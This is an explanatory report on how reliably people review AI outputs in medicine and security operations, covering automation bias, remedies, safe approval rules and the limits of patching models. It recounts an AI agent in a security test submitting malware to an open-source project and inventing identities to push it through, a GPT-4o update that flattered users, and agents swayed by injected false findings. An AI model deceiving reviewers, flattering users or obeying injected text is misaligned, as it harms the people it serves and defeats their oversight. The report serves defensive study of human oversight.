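An accurate AI can make a trial succeed even if the readers defer to its wrong advice. Suppose an inexperienced radiologist would rate 70% of mammograms correctly alone, and behaves with AI like those in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, the radiologist will improve to about 77% overall. If it is wrong in 30% of cases, as in the later part of the experiment, the figure falls to about 62%. The radiologist does equally well with or without the AI when it is wrong in about 16% of cases. The radiologist catches only a fifth of the AI's errors at all of these error rates, so the improvement at 5% comes entirely from the AI being right more often.

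The same calculation shows why good overall results are a poor guide to what will happen after a fault or an attack. A system could run for years with a 5% error rate, leading everyone to think that human review was working. If that rate then jumped to 30%, the reviewers would provide much less protection than the record suggested.

Errors are also more frequent in these experiments than in ordinary work, and it is hard to say how this affects the results. Sánchez reasonably argues that a test with wrong advice in 12 of 40 cases can't provide an estimate for routine screening. But radiologists wouldn't necessarily catch a larger share of errors in the clinic, because repeated bad advice in a test may make them suspicious. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.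 If this applies to screening, a better AI will make fewer errors, but its users will catch a smaller share of them.

The rarity of the disease also affects how many cancers reviewers catch. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* reports a test in which an unusually high share of the cases were cancers. Even without AI, the radiologists found markedly more of the cancers and raised markedly more false alarms than the original screening had. People who expect to find something look harder or call more things suspicious. The same effect may have helped the unaided readers in the eye-tracking study, who found 71% of the cancers that the AI missed.

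With AI support, the radiologists in this test raised fewer alarms. Their sensitivity fell by 7% and their specificity rose by 28%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many false alarms one would accept to find another cancer. The average time for two readers to judge an examination also fell, from 21 seconds to 13.

Expertise usually helps, but not always. Pathologists with more experience relied less on the AI, and very experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice better than beginners did. But in an older study of computer-aided mammography, the software raised the sensitivity of the weakest readers by 0.016 and lowered that of the six best by 0.145, according to the summary in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026). These findings are compatible because an expert may be less likely to follow any one piece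 of bad advice, but makes more correct judgments that bad advice can spoil and has less to gain from good advice.

Expertise can also fade. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland that compared colonoscopies they performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. They found an adenoma in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before and 22.4% after. The study covered only three months on each side and had no control group, so a change in patients could explain some or all of the fall. If the fall does reflect lost skill, a reviewer's catch rate measured when a system is introduced will be higher than their actual rate a year later.

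Task difficulty affects how often reviewers catch errors mainly by changing how much work it takes to check the AI's output. A colonoscopist can inspect a marked spot in a moment, but a physician verifying a language model's diagnosis has to redo much of the reasoning. Sánchez suggests that this explains why AI helped in screening but not with written cases. The explanation fits the results, though no trial has tested it directly.

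Reviewers can't detect some errors by checking one case at a time. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers later tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors who saw the alerts one patient at a time could not have noticed these error rates.

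The label "AI" may matter less than expected. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert, and their accuracy suffered to a similar extent in both cases. The cadets also changed their answers about equally often for an algorithm and for an analyst. Much of what people call automation bias may therefore be a general willingness to take advice when unsure.

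### Errors made on purpose

Almost none of this evidence involves someone trying to get a particular false answer past a particular reviewer. The pathology model made its own mistakes, as did the systems in MASAI and the sepsis study. In the mammography and aircraft experiments, researchers supplied the wrong advice, but they weren't targeting anyone in this way. The same is true of a trial with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI. Some received a language model's ordinary suggestions, while the others received suggestions with serious errors planted in three of six cases. The second group reasoned less accurately. Every participant had been trained, so the trial can't show whether training helped, but it does show that training didn't fully protect them from the errors.

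An attacker can choose which errors a reviewer sees and when. An error is probably most likely to get through if it comes in a case that is hard to check, after a long run of good advice, when the reviewer has learned to trust the system. Catch rates for accidental errors therefore probably overstate how often reviewers would catch deliberate ones. The best direct evidence is the test of doctored mammograms by Zhou and colleagues, in which even radiologists who were looking for fakes missed many of them.

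One documented case also comes from outside the laboratory. In July 2026, during a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), an AI agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented online identities to press for its approval. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that the attack failed after a student warned the project's maintainer that the submission contained malware. The student was an outsider who had examined the code independently, and a radiologist working through a queue alone doesn't have that kind of help.

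Using another AI system as the reviewer wouldn't necessarily be safer. Roy and colleagues had AI agents answer questions about medical images, then presented them with a false finding. The strongest model abandoned a correct answer in 1 of 13 cases when the finding came from a software tool, but in 10 of 13 when it came as a sentence attributed to a radiologist. The pilot used only 20 images, and the two versions of the finding differed in more than the named source. Still, anyone who can insert text into an agent's input can attribute it to a radiologist.

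## How can human review be made more reliable?

Most remedies for automation bias either make reviewers think before they accept the AI's answer or make that answer easier to check. Others change which cases reach the reviewer or add a second reviewer. Researchers have tested some remedies much more thoroughly than others, and nearly all take extra time.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

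One remedy is to hide the AI's answer until the reviewer has recorded a judgment, so that the answer cannot influence that judgment. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, a device that interrupts a quick, habitual decision and makes the person reason about the case. Checklists and diagnostic time-outs in medicine work similarly.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forcing designs in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements, some of them wrong. In one design, people decided first and could revise their answer after seeing the suggestion. In another, they had to click to see it, and in the third, they waited 30 seconds for it.

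People using these designs relied on wrong suggestions significantly less than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. They still followed some wrong suggestions in cases they would have judged better alone. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. People who enjoy mental effort benefited most from the designs.

Three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from an AI's recommendations in a task closer to a critical decision than swapping ingredients. The experiment, cited in *AI Watchdog* (2026), had 373 participants and concerned psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that forcing has made automation bias worse in some studies.

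*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports that the forcing designs in the original study also made people rely less on the AI's correct suggestions, and that these people performed no better than people without AI. Forcing may therefore make reviewers more sceptical in general without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. That could still be useful where wrongly accepting an answer does far more harm than wrongly rejecting one.

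At the hypothetical hospital group, a 30-second wait on each of its 100,000 scans would add 833 hours a year to the 5,000 hours the radiologists need at three minutes a scan, an increase of about a sixth. Radiologists who dislike the wait would probably look for ways around it.

Recording a first judgment has another use, because it lets the organisation measure how much the AI influences its reviewers. Rosbach and colleagues describe a standard measure, the weight of advice:

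weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

A doctor who puts a patient's cancer risk at 20%, sees the AI's estimate of 60% and settles on 40% has moved halfway towards the AI's estimate, giving it a weight of 0.5. People typically move about 30% of the way towards advice, and in one study general practitioners moved about 54% of the way towards an AI's estimate of cancer risk. Moving halfway is generally sensible if the advice is sound and independent. The organisation should worry if its reviewers move as far when the AI is wrong as when it is right.

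### Explanations

Having the AI explain itself may not help reviewers find flaws in its reasoning, because people often don't read explanations closely. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, and cite studies in which explanations increased over-reliance on the AI.

*AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. This fits the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain. For example, a written explanation of why a patient is at low risk gives the doctor more to read, and the doctor still has to go through the patient's records to check it.

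The effort needed to correct an error also affects how reliable human review is. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants reviewed AI suggestions in an annotation task. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. If the hospital's software lets a radiologist accept the AI's "clear" with one click but requires a written justification to override it, radiologists have an incentive to agree with the AI because it saves time. Making both choices equally quick would cost very little.

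### Showing uncertainty, and reviewing the least certain cases

Reviewers can use confidence scores to decide which answers need more attention, provided that the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the cases given a 10% chance of being urgent are urgent. Reviewers also need to know how to act on a given score, such as 10%.

The probability at which a reviewer should escalate a case depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm. If the chance that a case is real is *p*, the average harm from closing it is *p* times the harm of a miss, and the average harm from escalating it is (1 − *p*) times the harm of a false alarm. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the reviewer should escalate any case with a probability above 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. A reviewer who uses a 50% threshold will close many cases that should be escalated.

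Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, applied this rule to a public collection of network traffic. With one of their two models, missed attacks fell from 27,400 to 77, while false alarms rose from 12,034 to 18,007. This was a simulation with no human participants. It assumed that analysts would escalate every alert the rule selected, so it shows the effect of a lower threshold, not of a better display. Chowdhury and Tanvir also describe an experiment with 40 students and practitioners. Some passages read as if these participants had already been recruited, but the paper leaves the experiment to future work.

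An organisation can also use the AI's uncertainty to decide which cases people review. Suppose the hospital group ranks its 93,300 unflagged scans by the model's certainty, and the 10,000 it is least certain about contain 150 of the 200 misses. That share and the 80% catch rate for each reader are invented.

| Who reads the unflagged scans | Hours a year | Misses left |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 200 |
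| One reader, the 10,000 least certain | 500 | 80 |
| One reader, all of them | 4,665 | 40 |
| Two independent readers, all of them | 9,330 | 8 |

Reading the least certain scans takes about four hours for each miss caught, compared with 29 hours for reading everything. About one in 67 of the scans they read would be urgent, instead of one in 467, which may help the readers stay alert. But they would never see 50 of the misses, because the AI was confident in its wrong answers. After a fault or an attack, most misses could be of this kind, so the group should also have someone read a random sample of the other scans.

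### Training and planted test cases

Telling reviewers that an AI makes mistakes doesn't seem to be enough to make their review reliable. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound specialists, cites a chest X-ray study in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable.

More specific training might work better. For example, radiologists could study 50 scans that their model got wrong and learn that it tends to miss small collapsed lungs near the collarbone. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a medical review, recommends simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice, but it offers no trial showing that they reduce errors in later work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that people's first experiences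 with an AI system strongly shape how they use it later, which is a reason to show new staff the system's failures in their first week.

Kahn and colleagues are optimistic that military training can reduce automation bias, but their comparison of cadets with the public can't show that training caused the difference between the two groups. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which interventions at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias beforehand.

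Airports train and test baggage screeners with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real passengers' bags, then displays a message saying that it was a test. Screeners see threats far more often than they otherwise would, and the airport learns how many they catch.

The hospital group could do the same with old scans whose diagnosis is certain. If it slipped five urgent scans a week into the unflagged pile, each marked "clear", reading them would take about 13 hours a year. After ten weeks, readers with an 80% catch rate would find about 40 of the 50, while readers with a 40% rate would find about 20. The group would then know whether its readers were likely to miss 40 urgent scans a year or 120.

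The readers would also see an urgent scan about every 10 hours instead of every 23. In the breast-screening test where cancers were unusually common, radiologists found a higher proportion of them, so planting cases may raise the catch rate as well as measure it. If so, the measured rate would apply only while the planting continued. It would also cover only the kinds of error the hospital thought to plant. The software must also identify each planted scan as soon as the reader has made a decision, so that nobody phones a patient about a scan that isn't theirs.

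### A second reader

At the hospital group, having a second reader check every unflagged scan would catch 32 more misses and take another 4,665 hours, or about 146 hours per additional miss caught. That could be a reasonable amount of work to prevent deaths, but the calculation assumes that the second reader doesn't know what the first one decided. A senior doctor who signs off a junior's report has already seen the junior's conclusion and may anchor on it, just as the junior anchored on the AI's.

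A cheaper arrangement is to have the AI do the second reading. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* reports that emergency specialists looking for collapsed lungs improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases. The paper also warns that junior doctors, who can gain most from a correct alert, may be harmed most by a wrong one. This arrangement suits organisations that want to catch human errors, but it provides no independent check on the AI's errors.

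### Security operations centres

Many of these problems occur together in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's computers for attacks. Its analysts review alerts from detection software and either close each one or escalate it for investigation. Analysts at a large centre may face tens of thousands of alerts a day, nearly all of them harmless. So many false alarms wear down their attention until they overlook a real one, a problem known as alert fatigue.

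Language models could take over much of this sorting. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations about how they use such models and what worries them. Participants rated five risks, and over-reliance was rated highest in almost all the interviews. They feared that an analyst would trust a model that had wrongly dismissed an attack. One security chief said their team had gone from chasing false alarms to missing attacks.

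The practitioners mostly blamed people and working conditions for over-reliance. They mentioned inexperience, time pressure, exhaustion, explanations that sound convincing even when wrong, and a weaker sense of responsibility when a machine shares the decision. One manager said that when a model works well, somebody skips a check, then skips it again, and eventually the model is making decisions that nobody chose to give it. A few practitioners admitted that they didn't always verify the output.

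A majority wanted the models to risk false alarms rather than miss attacks, and to leave the final check to people. This makes sense for a single alert, since a missed attack is far worse than five wasted minutes, but across thousands of alerts it recreates the overload that made the centres want automation. The manager who described the skipped checks also had a model that kept reporting the company's nightly backups as possible data theft, because it had no information showing that they were routine.

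Nearly all the practitioners suggested having the model look up relevant records before it answers, but only one reported doing this. Some described experienced colleagues checking the model's output by hand. The sample was small, voluntary and mostly Western European, and the researchers had included over-reliance in their list of risks, which may have made it more prominent. Still, the concern comes from people who review machine output for a living and don't trust themselves to keep doing it carefully.

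Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, measured how well language models sort alerts. They replayed four days of recorded company data containing a staged attack and had AI agents investigate 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from the attack. The agents missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts, depending on which of five common ways of organising their reasoning they used.

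The agents often treated an empty search as proof that an alert was harmless. One method dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned records. Asking an agent to review its own reasoning introduced more errors than it corrected. In one method, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong. In another, it corrected 25 and made 132 wrong.

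Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent investigates an alert and makes a decision, a second challenges that decision without seeing the first one's private reasoning, and a third judges between them. The judge needs stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. The system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts (7 of 225) and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

Most of the improvement in catching attacks seems to come from better rules for gathering evidence and committing to a decision, not from the debate with the challenger. In a smaller test on 300 alerts, the investigating agent alone caught 92.6% of the attack alerts, as many as the full system, and used less than a fifth of the computing. However, the full system raised fewer false alarms.

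The benchmark is also easier than real work because 18% of its alerts came from an attack. If a centre received 10,000 alerts a day, 10 of them real, and the system performed as it did in the test, it would escalate about 127 alerts, of which about 10 would be real. At five minutes each, checking those would take under 11 hours, compared with 833 hours for all 10,000. But more than nine in ten escalated alerts would still be false, and nobody has tested how carefully analysts would check them. The main results also come from GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. All but five of the attack alerts came from two noisy kinds of scanning.

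Centres that use one model to check another tool's output should start with the tool's claims that something is safe. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave language models code along with notes from an analysis tool, some of which were false. False notes that a safety check was present lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False notes that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models often looked for the check and found it. Instructions in the prompt did not reliably help. Verifying each note in a separate step recovered 12 points for one model, but the gain for a second model was smaller and could have been due to chance.

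Attackers can also target the reviewer, and a remedy tested only on accidental errors may do less against them.

### Is there time for a person to approve?

All these remedies slow the reviewer down, and some people argue that review is already too slow. A 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that a defender who waits for human approval will lose to an attacker whose software acts without it. The article cites an industry tracker, according to which the average time between a vulnerability's disclosure and its first known use by attackers fell from a year in about 2021 to a day in 2026.

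The article's second argument, which doesn't depend on speed, is that a reviewer adds little without redoing the AI's work, and redoing it leaves little reason to use the AI. Approval from someone who doesn't understand the work adds delay but no protection. The article's example from outside AI is a Microsoft programme in which engineers in China maintained US government systems and American "escorts" entered their changes, often without understanding them.

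This second argument is partly right, but the choice isn't always so stark. A colonoscopist can check a marked spot in a moment without repeating the whole search. The speed figures are also less relevant than they seem, because the time attackers take to exploit a new vulnerability mainly affects how fast an organisation must patch. It doesn't show how many minutes an analyst has to approve a response once an intruder is inside.

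Practitioners disagree about this too. One analyst interviewed by Thurner and colleagues considered automated responses too risky. Another thought delay was the greater danger, since an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. They may have been picturing different actions, since locking one account is a nuisance but cutting off a critical server can stop a business. The Cipher Brief's article itself recommends rules that separate reversible actions from irreversible ones, and it doesn't propose removing people from lethal decisions now.

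### A rule for deciding when to wait

Reversibility, harm and the time available can be combined into a rule with three parts:

1. If staff can undo a wrong action before it does serious harm, and waiting would be costly, let the AI act and have a person check soon afterwards.
2. If a wrong action could do serious harm that nobody can undo, require approval from someone who has independent information and enough time to use it.
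3. If there is no time for a proper review of such an action, have the AI take a smaller, reversible step that buys time.

For the first part, an organisation can compare two expected losses. Waiting for approval is worthwhile if

*c* × (1 − *p*) × *W* > *p* × *D*

Here *p* is the chance that the AI is right, *W* is the harm a wrong action does even after someone undoes it, *D* is the extra harm a real threat causes during the wait, and *c* is the share of wrong actions the reviewer would stop. The formula leaves out right actions that the reviewer wrongly blocks, so it slightly overstates the value of review. Under the formula, a reviewer who stops 20% of wrong actions is worth a quarter as much as one who stops 80%.

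Suppose a hospital's AI flags suspicious laptops and is right about one in five. A wrong isolation costs $200 in lost work, a 15-minute wait for review lets a real intruder do $5,000 of extra damage on average, and the analyst stops 80% of wrong isolations. Review then saves an average of $128 per flagged laptop (0.8 × 0.8 × $200) but costs $1,000 (0.2 × $5,000), so the AI should isolate the laptop at once. The hospital should exempt any computer that controls or monitors treatment. It should also limit how many laptops the AI can isolate in an hour, because isolating 500 is a major action.

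A person should approve any decision by an AI to shut down a hospital network, because switching the network back on doesn't undo a missed drug interaction or an ambulance sent elsewhere. Ransomware may spread faster than anyone can decide, so the AI should be free to isolate infected machines and block outside connections that no treatment depends on while it calls the person on duty. If the hospital fears that nobody will answer at 3 a.m., its managers and doctors can agree in advance on the exact conditions for a wider shutdown, so that people still make the decision and have time to think about it.

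Clinicians usually have hours to decide whether to discharge a patient, and a patient who collapses at home may die before the hospital can correct the mistake. A clinician should therefore examine the patient and record a judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation. The hospital could still let the AI put a discharge on hold without a clinician's approval, since a wrong hold usually occupies a bed for only a few hours. That permission needs a limit, because if the AI holds 40 patients on a full ward, people in the emergency department will be waiting for those beds.

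## What can a software update fix in an AI system?

A reviewer who catches an AI system's error corrects only that case, and the error can recur. A software update can remove the cause, but how completely depends on where the fault lies. In ordinary software, a programmer can find and replace the faulty lines. A trained model has no such lines, so its developer has to retrain it, which can also change outputs that were right.

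### Five layers

| Layer | What a flaw looks like | Who fixes it | How the operator learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating systems and network devices | An intruder can get in or take control | The product's maker | The maker's security notices and government lists |
| Machine-learning libraries and model servers | Opening a file or answering a request runs an attacker's code | The library's developers, then any vendor whose product contains it | The same notices, if the operator knows it has the component |
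| Model files | Someone has hidden code in the file or altered the model | The publisher, by supplying a clean file | A file that doesn't match the publisher's original |
| Learned behaviour | The model misses cases or obeys an attacker's text | The developer, by retraining | Mostly its own monitoring |
| Looked-up data | A record is false or out of date | Whoever keeps the data, often the operator | An audit, a complaint or a wrong answer |

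The warning system works best for the first two layers. Each publicly known vulnerability gets a CVE number, which identifies it in every notice and database. CISA keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, a list of vulnerabilities that attackers have already used. According to ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026), CISA added flaws in Langflow, an AI tool, and in two ordinary products in August 2026. N-central lets IT firms manage their customers' computers remotely, and Tomcat runs web applications. A hospital could depend on both without thinking of either as part of its AI system.

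Libraries are harder to track because they come inside other products. If the chest-scan vendor built its system on a library with a known flaw, the library's developers might release a fix, but the hospital group stays exposed until the vendor includes it. The group can ask the vendor for a list of the product's components. Without one, its staff could read every security notice and not realise that any of them applied to the scan server.

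Someone can damage a model by changing the numbers that make it up, without adding any code for a virus scanner to find. Comparing the file's digital fingerprint with the one the publisher provides would reveal the change, but not any harm already in the model when the publisher released it.

The data an AI system looks up is the easiest part to correct. If an AI assistant reads drug doses from a database, correcting a dose there fixes the next answer, as long as the assistant doesn't keep an old copy. But if the model learned the wrong dose in training, correcting the database doesn't change what it learned.

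### Two flaws in AI software

PyTorch is a widely used library for building and running models. Some model files can contain program instructions as well as numbers, so opening a stranger's file can run the stranger's code. PyTorch offered a restricted loading mode to prevent this, and its official documentation presented that mode as safe. Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434* reproduces the report by the researcher Ji'an Zhou, who showed that a file loaded in this mode could still run an attacker's code. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, lists version 2.5.1 and earlier as affected and 2.6.0 as the fix.

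Users who had followed the official advice were therefore vulnerable until they updated. The patch changed the library, so it protects against malicious files that an organisation opens after updating, but it can't undo what an earlier file did.

Langflow, a popular tool for building AI agents, has a function that lets people run a public workflow without logging in. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), this function also accepted a workflow definition from the visitor, including program code, and ran the code on the server with no restrictions. Langflow's developers fixed the flaw in version 1.9.0. They had fixed a similar flaw in 2025 by requiring a login, but this function was meant for people without accounts, so the new fix had to stop the server from running visitors' code while keeping it open to them.

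CISA added this flaw to the KEV on 25 March 2026. Its instructions, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), were to apply the vendor's remedy or, if there was none, stop using the product. *U.S. CISA adds a Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog* (Paganini, 2026) gives the flaw's severity score as 9.3 out of 10. The PyTorch flaw has the same score, but Docker Scout lists its forecast chance of exploitation as only about 0.2%. Severity measures how bad an attack could be, so an operator also needs a list such as the KEV to see which flaws attackers are using.

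Updating Langflow to 1.9.0 fixed the March flaw but didn't keep Langflow safe for long. The flaw that CISA added in August affected every version from 1.0.0 to 1.10.0, including 1.9.0. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-13448* describes another flaw, in the same public function, that affected versions up to 1.10.1. Langflow checked public workflows against a list of forbidden components, but the list left out several that could run code.

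A list of forbidden inputs fails as soon as someone finds a harmful one that isn't on it. Ordinary software can be stricter and refuse all input from untrusted sources except what the programmer has expressly allowed. Language model developers can't impose such a rule on what the model learns.

### Why learned behaviour has no patch

A model stores what it has learned in numbers called weights, often many millions of them, and each can affect many outputs. If the chest-scan model misses small collapsed lungs, no single weight causes the error. The developer can train it on more scans of collapsed lungs, but this adjusts weights throughout the model and may change how it classifies some scans of pneumonia.

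Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, measured how much a newer model preserves of what an older one got right. Their compatibility score is

compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right

A compatibility score of 1 means the new version makes no new errors. Bansal and colleagues trained old and new versions of two kinds of model for three tasks: predicting reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans. The new version was better at ranking cases by risk in all six comparisons, but compatibility scores ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. In the worst comparison, on hospital deaths, the new version made errors on 60% of the cases the old one got right.

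These figures probably overstate what happens in a routine update, because the old versions were trained on 200 examples and the new ones on 5,000, a much bigger jump than a vendor would usually make with a working product. The experiment still shows that a new version with a better overall score may fail on cases the old one got right.

With prompt injection, attackers can adapt to each update. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 NCSC article by David C, explains why SQL injection can be fixed and prompt injection may not be. It lists three lines of research: detecting malicious text, marking which parts of the input are data, and training the model to prioritise its real instructions over anything in the data that looks like an instruction. Only the last is a model update. All three can make an attack less likely to work, but none removes the underlying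 weakness.

David C gives no figure for how much such training helps, and any figure would need careful reading. Suppose an update cuts the chance that a malicious referral letter fools the model from 20% to 1%. An attacker who can send 100 letters, each with an independent 1% chance of working, still has a 63% chance that at least one works. The testers would also have measured that 1% using only attacks they had thought of. David C warns against filters that block known malicious phrases, because an attacker can endlessly reword an attack, and a model trained only on known attacks may have a similar weakness. A vendor's claim of "99% blocked" therefore means little unless the vendor also states how many attempts the testers allowed and whether they could adapt their attacks to the new version.

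Organisations can limit the damage with ordinary code around the model. David C recommends that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level, a rule that came out of an online discussion between two developers. At the hospital group, a model that reads referral letters could suggest a priority but have no access to the controls that reorder the queue. If the code that enforces this has a bug, programmers can patch it in the usual way. David C also suggests logging failed attempts to use tools, since attackers usually need several tries to get an attack working. If the organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, a language model may be the wrong choice.

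### When a better model makes the team worse

An update can also disrupt human review. People who work with an AI system for months learn where it tends to be wrong. If an update changes where the errors occur, that knowledge misleads them.

Bansal and colleagues tested this with a game for online workers. In each of 150 rounds, a player had to decide whether an object was defective. The player could accept the recommendation of an AI named Marvin, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong. Alternatively, the player could get a guaranteed correct answer but earn nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so a player who always accepted would break even on average. To make money, players had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

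After half the rounds, some players got an updated Marvin that was right 85% of the time. When the update introduced no new errors, for example when Marvin went from getting all blue squares wrong to getting only small ones wrong, players earned more. When the update made errors on objects that Marvin had previously got right, players had to discover those errors by losing money on them, and they did worse than players whose Marvin had stayed at 80%.

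The game isn't much like hospital work. A radiologist can read a scan without the AI, whereas the players could not judge the objects themselves. But the players learned after every round whether they had been right, while a radiologist may wait weeks for a diagnosis to be confirmed, or never find out. Radiologists could therefore take much longer to relearn a model's weak spots after an update.

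An update can make an AI more accurate and still put more patients at risk. Suppose the hospital group has readers check the scans that its AI doesn't flag, and a new version of the AI misses 160 urgent scans a year instead of 200. It finds 120 that the old version would have missed, but misses 80 that the old version would have found. The readers catch 80% of the familiar kinds of miss but only 40% of the new kinds, because they have learned to trust the AI on those scans. With the old version, 40 urgent scans a year got past both the AI and the readers. With the new one, 64 do, of which 16 are familiar kinds of miss and 48 are new kinds.

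Developers can reduce this problem in training. Normally, training penalises a model for every error equally, whatever an earlier version did. Bansal and colleagues added an extra penalty for errors on cases that the old version got right:

total penalty = ordinary penalty + λ × penalty on cases the old version got right

A larger λ makes the new version preserve more of the old one's successes. In their tests, developers could gain some compatibility with almost no loss of accuracy, but beyond a certain point each further gain required a larger loss. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (Martinez, Gal and colleagues, 2020) eased this trade-off by tailoring the penalty to individual users. The improvement averaged about 20% and reached 300% for some users. In a hospital, though, giving each radiologist a slightly different model would mean testing every model, so a single compatible version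 with a clear account of its new errors may be more practical.

### An update that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

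OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of how a sycophantic update came to be released. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Together, the changes probably weakened the training signal that had limited flattery.

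The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' concerns. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when automated tests and user trials go well.

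OpenAI completed the release on a Friday and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. That night, it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, a change that took effect much faster than retraining could have. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A bad update would be harder to notice in a hospital's scan model than in ChatGPT, because the hospital has far fewer cases to learn from. The hospital group sees about 22 urgent scans in four days. If an update doubled the share that the AI misses from 10% to 20%, staff would find about four misses instead of two, which could easily be chance. The two systems also differ in that ChatGPT isn't a system for critical decisions and a scan model can't flatter its users.

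The hospital might not know that the model had been updated. OpenAI didn't announce this update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. An organisation that uses a vendor's online model should therefore have a contract that lets it stay on a fixed version until it has tested the next one.

### How the FDA approves changes in advance

Validation means showing, with evidence, that a system does its job well enough for its intended use. That evidence applies to the version tested, so the Swedish screening trial, for example, can't show that a later version of the software would do equally well.

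US law has traditionally required medical device manufacturers to apply again to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a significant change. For AI, this could mean applying each time they retrain the model, and hospitals would have to use an outdated version while they waited. The FDA now lets manufacturers submit planned changes with the original application. If it authorises the plan, they can make those changes without applying again.

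The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks for three parts:

- a description of each planned change, such as retraining on scans from a new type of scanner;
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing it, with pass marks set in advance;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

The FDA's August 2025 edition of the guidance keeps these parts. FDA staff stressed in a webinar for manufacturers, *Final Guidance* (2025), that the plans are optional. Manufacturers can't use them to give a device a new purpose. Healthcare Dive reports that the FDA has authorised plans through all three of its main routes to market.

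Manufacturers should compare each new version with both the original and the most recent one, so that small losses don't accumulate. If the chest-scan vendor compared each update only with the last and allowed detection of urgent scans to drop by one percentage point each time, five updates could pass while detection fell from 90% to 85%. The hospital group would then miss 100 more urgent scans a year. The FDA also wants manufacturers to test changes in combination, which might have exposed GPT-4o's problem if OpenAI had known what to look for.

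If a new version fails a test, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the change. However, the manufacturer may test again if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. This exception is reasonable if, say, a damaged file spoiled the test, but it could let a manufacturer explain away an unwelcome result.

The FDA also recommends telling users what has changed and how the device now performs. This helps only partly with the problem Bansal and colleagues found, because a radiologist who hears that detection has risen from 90% to 92% doesn't know which scans the new version has started to miss.

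### Checks before a new version goes live

Whether or not the vendor has a plan of this kind, the hospital group should repeat several checks on its own data before it switches:

1. Find out what changed in every layer, including libraries, thresholds and standing instructions as well as the model.
2. Run the old and new versions on the same stored scans with known diagnoses, which the vendor has not used for training. Count misses and false alarms separately for each site, scanner and patient group.
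3. Compare the results with the version in use and the version the group first approved, against limits written down beforehand.
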